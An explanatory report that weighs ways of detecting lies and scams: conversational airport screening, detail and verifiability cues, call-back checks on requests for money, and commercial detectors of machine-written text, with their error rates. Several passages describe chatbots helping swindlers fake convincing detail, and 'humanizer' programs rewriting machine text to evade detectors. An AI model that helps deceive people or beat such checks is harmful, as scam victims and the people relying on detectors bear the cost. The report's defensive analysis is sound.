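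The researchers recruited 204 people to go through security with a false identity and cover story. Each had a week to prepare and earned £60, plus £60 more for getting past the agents, according to the University of Sussex's *Airport security study shows fraudsters more likely to be caught through conversation*. Agents saw about 1,000 genuine passengers for every mock one and did not know which were which. Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* reports that 79 of the agents had trained in the conversational method and 83 in the signs method.

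*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015), a set of slides about the trial, divides the conversation into three stages. The agent first puts the passenger at ease and gets a sense of how they normally talk. The agent then asks open questions that commit the passenger to a particular story. Finally, the agent tests the story by asking about something the passenger ought to know if it is true. For example, the agent might ask a passenger who claims to teach at a university how they get from the station to their office. After three such cycles, the agent decides whether to let the passenger through.

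Agents who used the conversational method caught 66% of the mock passengers, while agents who looked for signs caught about 3%. Each group also stopped about 3% of genuine passengers. The usual formulas give a d′ of about 2.3 for the conversational method and zero for the signs method. That gap is far larger than any produced by teaching people the signs of lying.

Most stops would still be false alarms because mock passengers were so rare. Among 100,000 genuine passengers and 100 mock ones, the conversational method would stop 3,000 genuine passengers and 66 mock ones, so about one stop in 46 would be correct. With the signs method, one stop in 1,000 would be correct, the same as stopping people at random. The false-alarm rates come only from genuine passengers who agreed afterwards to take part and who may not be typical.

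The method was little trouble for honest passengers. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent*, surveyed 60 genuine passengers from each group. The conversations lasted about three minutes, roughly as long as the other interviews. The agents asked fewer questions (10 on average, against 27), and passengers said much more in reply (203 words, against 26). They also rated the experience more enjoyable (4.5 out of 5, against 3.1). Some found it odd, and one objected to being asked about their history.

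There are reasons to expect lower accuracy outside the airport trial. Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company. Verschuere and colleagues also cite a synthesis of experiments on a similar approach, in which interviewers ask unexpected questions, encourage people to say more and make lying more mentally demanding. Accuracy in those experiments was 60%, or 55% after correcting for publication bias, compared with about 81% in the airport trial (the average of the two rates of correct decisions). The mock passengers in that trial had to keep up an entire false identity, which may have given agents more chances to catch them than a lie about one event would.

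The trial also compared two complete packages, so it can't show how much of the success came from checking facts. The agents also watched for changes in behaviour, such as answers becoming evasive or erratic, which are a kind of cue. But unlike someone using a list of signs, the agent compares a person's answers with their earlier ones and doesn't expect every liar to behave alike.

A reader can also question the sender by replying to a suspicious message. But questioning works partly because liars struggle to invent answers under pressure, and a chatbot can invent them easily. If a swindler uses one to impersonate a landlord, a question about the neighbourhood will get a fluent and probably correct answer. A question about what the plumber fixed last month is better, because the chatbot can't look it up. Even that fails if the swindler has broken into the landlord's email account and can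 read the old messages.

### Judging by detail

Someone reading a review or a statement usually can't question its author, so a sign visible in the text would be more convenient. Amount of detail is the best candidate. Verschuere and colleagues' participants used it to sort true alibis from false ones fairly well, and two further experiments in their series suggest that the result was not limited to those alibis. With transcripts of interviews in German, people who rated detail gave honest accounts clearly higher ratings than lies (d = 0.75), while people who rated truthfulness directly did not (d = 0.01). A judgment took about a minute. It made no difference whether people knew that the purpose was to catch liars, so knowing this did not make them fall back on their usual stereotypes.

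Telling people to look for detail can also go wrong. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, native Arabic speakers watched an interview with either a truthful person or a liar. Of those who saw the liar, 43% recognised the deception without this instruction, but only 23% did with it. The instruction also made people find the interviewee more believable. The liar's account was less detailed than the truthful one, but viewers saw only one account, and it may have seemed detailed enough. The study used only one liar, so the result could be a quirk of that person. Still, it suggests that people need a clear standard for how much detail is enough, like the cut-off of six out of ten that Verschuere and colleagues gave their interviewers.

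*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* argues that total detail is unsuitable for lie detection in practice, even though it seems to be the most diagnostic verbal sign. Researchers usually measure it by transcribing an interview and counting the pieces of information, which a border guard has no time to do. Verschuere and colleagues' live interviewers needed only a quick rating from 0 to 10, which partly answers the objection. Written messages are already text, so counting is no obstacle there.

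Language models are a more serious problem for this sign. The live interviewers' cut-off caught 67% of lies. If a chatbot had made the lies as detailed as the honest accounts, the cut-off would have caught only 9% of them, the same as the share of honest accounts it wrongly flagged. If the chatbot had made the lies more detailed than the honest accounts, a lack of detail would have indicated honesty, yet people who write briefly would have attracted the most suspicion. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) concerns deliberate attempts to defeat this kind of judgment.

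Verifiability, the other sign that did well in Verschuere and colleagues' experiments, may hold up better, depending on how people use it. They defined a verifiable activity as one that a camera or a document recorded, or that an identifiable witness saw. According to *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, liars tend to leave out such details to reduce the risk of exposure. A chatbot that invents a receipt number runs no such risk, and neither does an anonymous swindler who will be gone before anyone checks. Checkable details alone are therefore weak evidence that a machine-written message is honest, but checking one gives the reader evidence that doesn't depend on how the text was written.

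### Checking through another channel

Official advice on scams now includes a check of this kind. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports that the FTC warned in a November alert that scammers can clone a loved one's voice. Huffman advises anyone who gets an unexpected request for money or a security code to pause and verify it "through a phone number or app you already trust". Because the request itself triggers the check, the recipient doesn't have to decide whether the message sounds like a machine or whether the sender seems nervous.

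The losses are large enough to justify a lot of checking. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. If a check takes two minutes and people's time is worth $20 an hour, about 60,000 checks would cost as much as one such loss. Most victims probably lose less than the average, because a few large losses would raise it and people may be more likely to report large losses than small ones.

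In an invented example, a person receives 10,000 messages over perhaps a year or two, and 100 of them are scams. Three hundred of the messages ask for money, a password or a security code, including 90 of the scams. Following the rule and checking all 300 would take ten hours in total and catch up to 90 scams, but it would delay 210 honest requests. Someone who judged the messages by eye as well as the NEST-Phish participants did would catch 75 scams and wrongly flag 1,109 honest messages.

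The advantage depends on people following the rule. The reader would have to make the check for at least 83% of the scam requests to catch as many as the NEST-Phish participants, and scammers work hard to prevent that check. In Huffman's example, a caller who sounds like a grandchild needs money right away after a car accident and asks the grandparent to keep it secret. The urgency and secrecy discourage the grandparent from pausing or calling anyone else. The FBI's totals can't show how often the advice works, because someone who calls the real grandchild and loses nothing may never file a complaint. A good test would randomly assign people to learn either the rule or a list of signs, send both groups simulated requests for money weeks later, and count how many people in each group call to check.

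Checking through another channel shows whether the supposed sender really sent the message, which exposes most impersonations, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. It doesn't show whether a real sender is honest. Investment scams made up more than $632 million of the reported losses, about 71%, and a victim who has dealt only with a fraudulent adviser may have no independent number to ring and may trust only the app the adviser told them to install. Ringing a celebrity's real office could expose a faked endorsement, but few investors are likely to try. For these scams, people need to look up the firm with a regulator or ask someone who has nothing to gain.

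The rule causes some delay for honest senders. A bank can reduce the delay by making sure its published number reaches someone who can confirm the request, but this is harder for a small business contacting a customer for the first time. A second-language writer and a native speaker who both ask for a bank transfer are checked with the same phone call, and nobody has to accuse either of them of anything. Reporting a suspicious email to an employer's security team, which worked well in Lain and colleagues' trial, has a similar advantage because specialists do the checking.

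### Leaving authorship to software

Some people need to know whether a machine wrote a text, including teachers who have banned chatbots and editors who want human contributors. For them, software is probably the best replacement for a list of signs.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on counterparts to each written by four leading models. Every detector gives a text a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the errors with a cut-off of 0.5, except in the last column, which covers passages of under 50 words and gives ranges across types of text.

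| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed, depending on the model | Very short human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% | 0% to 2.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% | Rejected some as too short |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0% to 3.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 29% to 49% |

The free detector, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged nearly everything. The commercial detectors were far better than untrained readers, but only Pangram was good at catching texts altered by a "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine text to evade detection. GPTZero missed about half or more of these texts in most categories. Pangram's result of no errors in 1,992 texts is impressive, but it is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%.

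Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide what share of honest writers it is willing to flag by mistake, then set the detector's cut-off to stay within that limit. Human judges also have to choose a cut-off, but software can apply one consistently. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the machine text, while the other commercial detectors needed a looser limit to do well. Jabarian and Imas expect their results to become outdated, and suggest regular public audits, like stress tests for banks.

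Human writing from before 2020 is also an easy comparison, because nobody then had picked up habits from chatbots. Desai and colleagues got a less reassuring result with newer text. Gemini 4 Carbon, the language model that had wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English human texts, flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. Across the leading models they tested, the rate on these articles ranged from 0.5% to 5%. Some of the flagged articles may really have been machine-written, since the only evidence that a person wrote them was Pangram's verdict. (One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs.)

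The difference between a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and one of 5% matters a great deal to the people being judged. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the software catches 97% of them, it makes 97 correct accusations. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it also makes four or five false ones. At 5%, it makes 45, so about a third of the accused students are innocent. Both shares are much lower than the 79% for the human reader in the earlier example, but neither is low enough for a flag alone to justify punishment. Some of the tests of bias suggest that writers whose style resembles a machine's may face more than their share of the errors. Software is also weakest on the most common ambiguous case, a person's own text that a chatbot has polished.

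Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with one of the language models and $376 with Pangram.

Software might also help detect some impersonations by identifying the human author. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, without being given a list of candidates. But these models recognise people whose writing they have probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar, so it would be little help in checking whether a message is really from someone's brother. The same ability also makes it harder for honest people to write anonymously.

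Even excellent software for detecting machine-written text can't establish from authorship alone whether a message is a scam or a review is fake. A website that screens hotel reviews would get better evidence from a booking record, which shows whether the reviewer stayed there.
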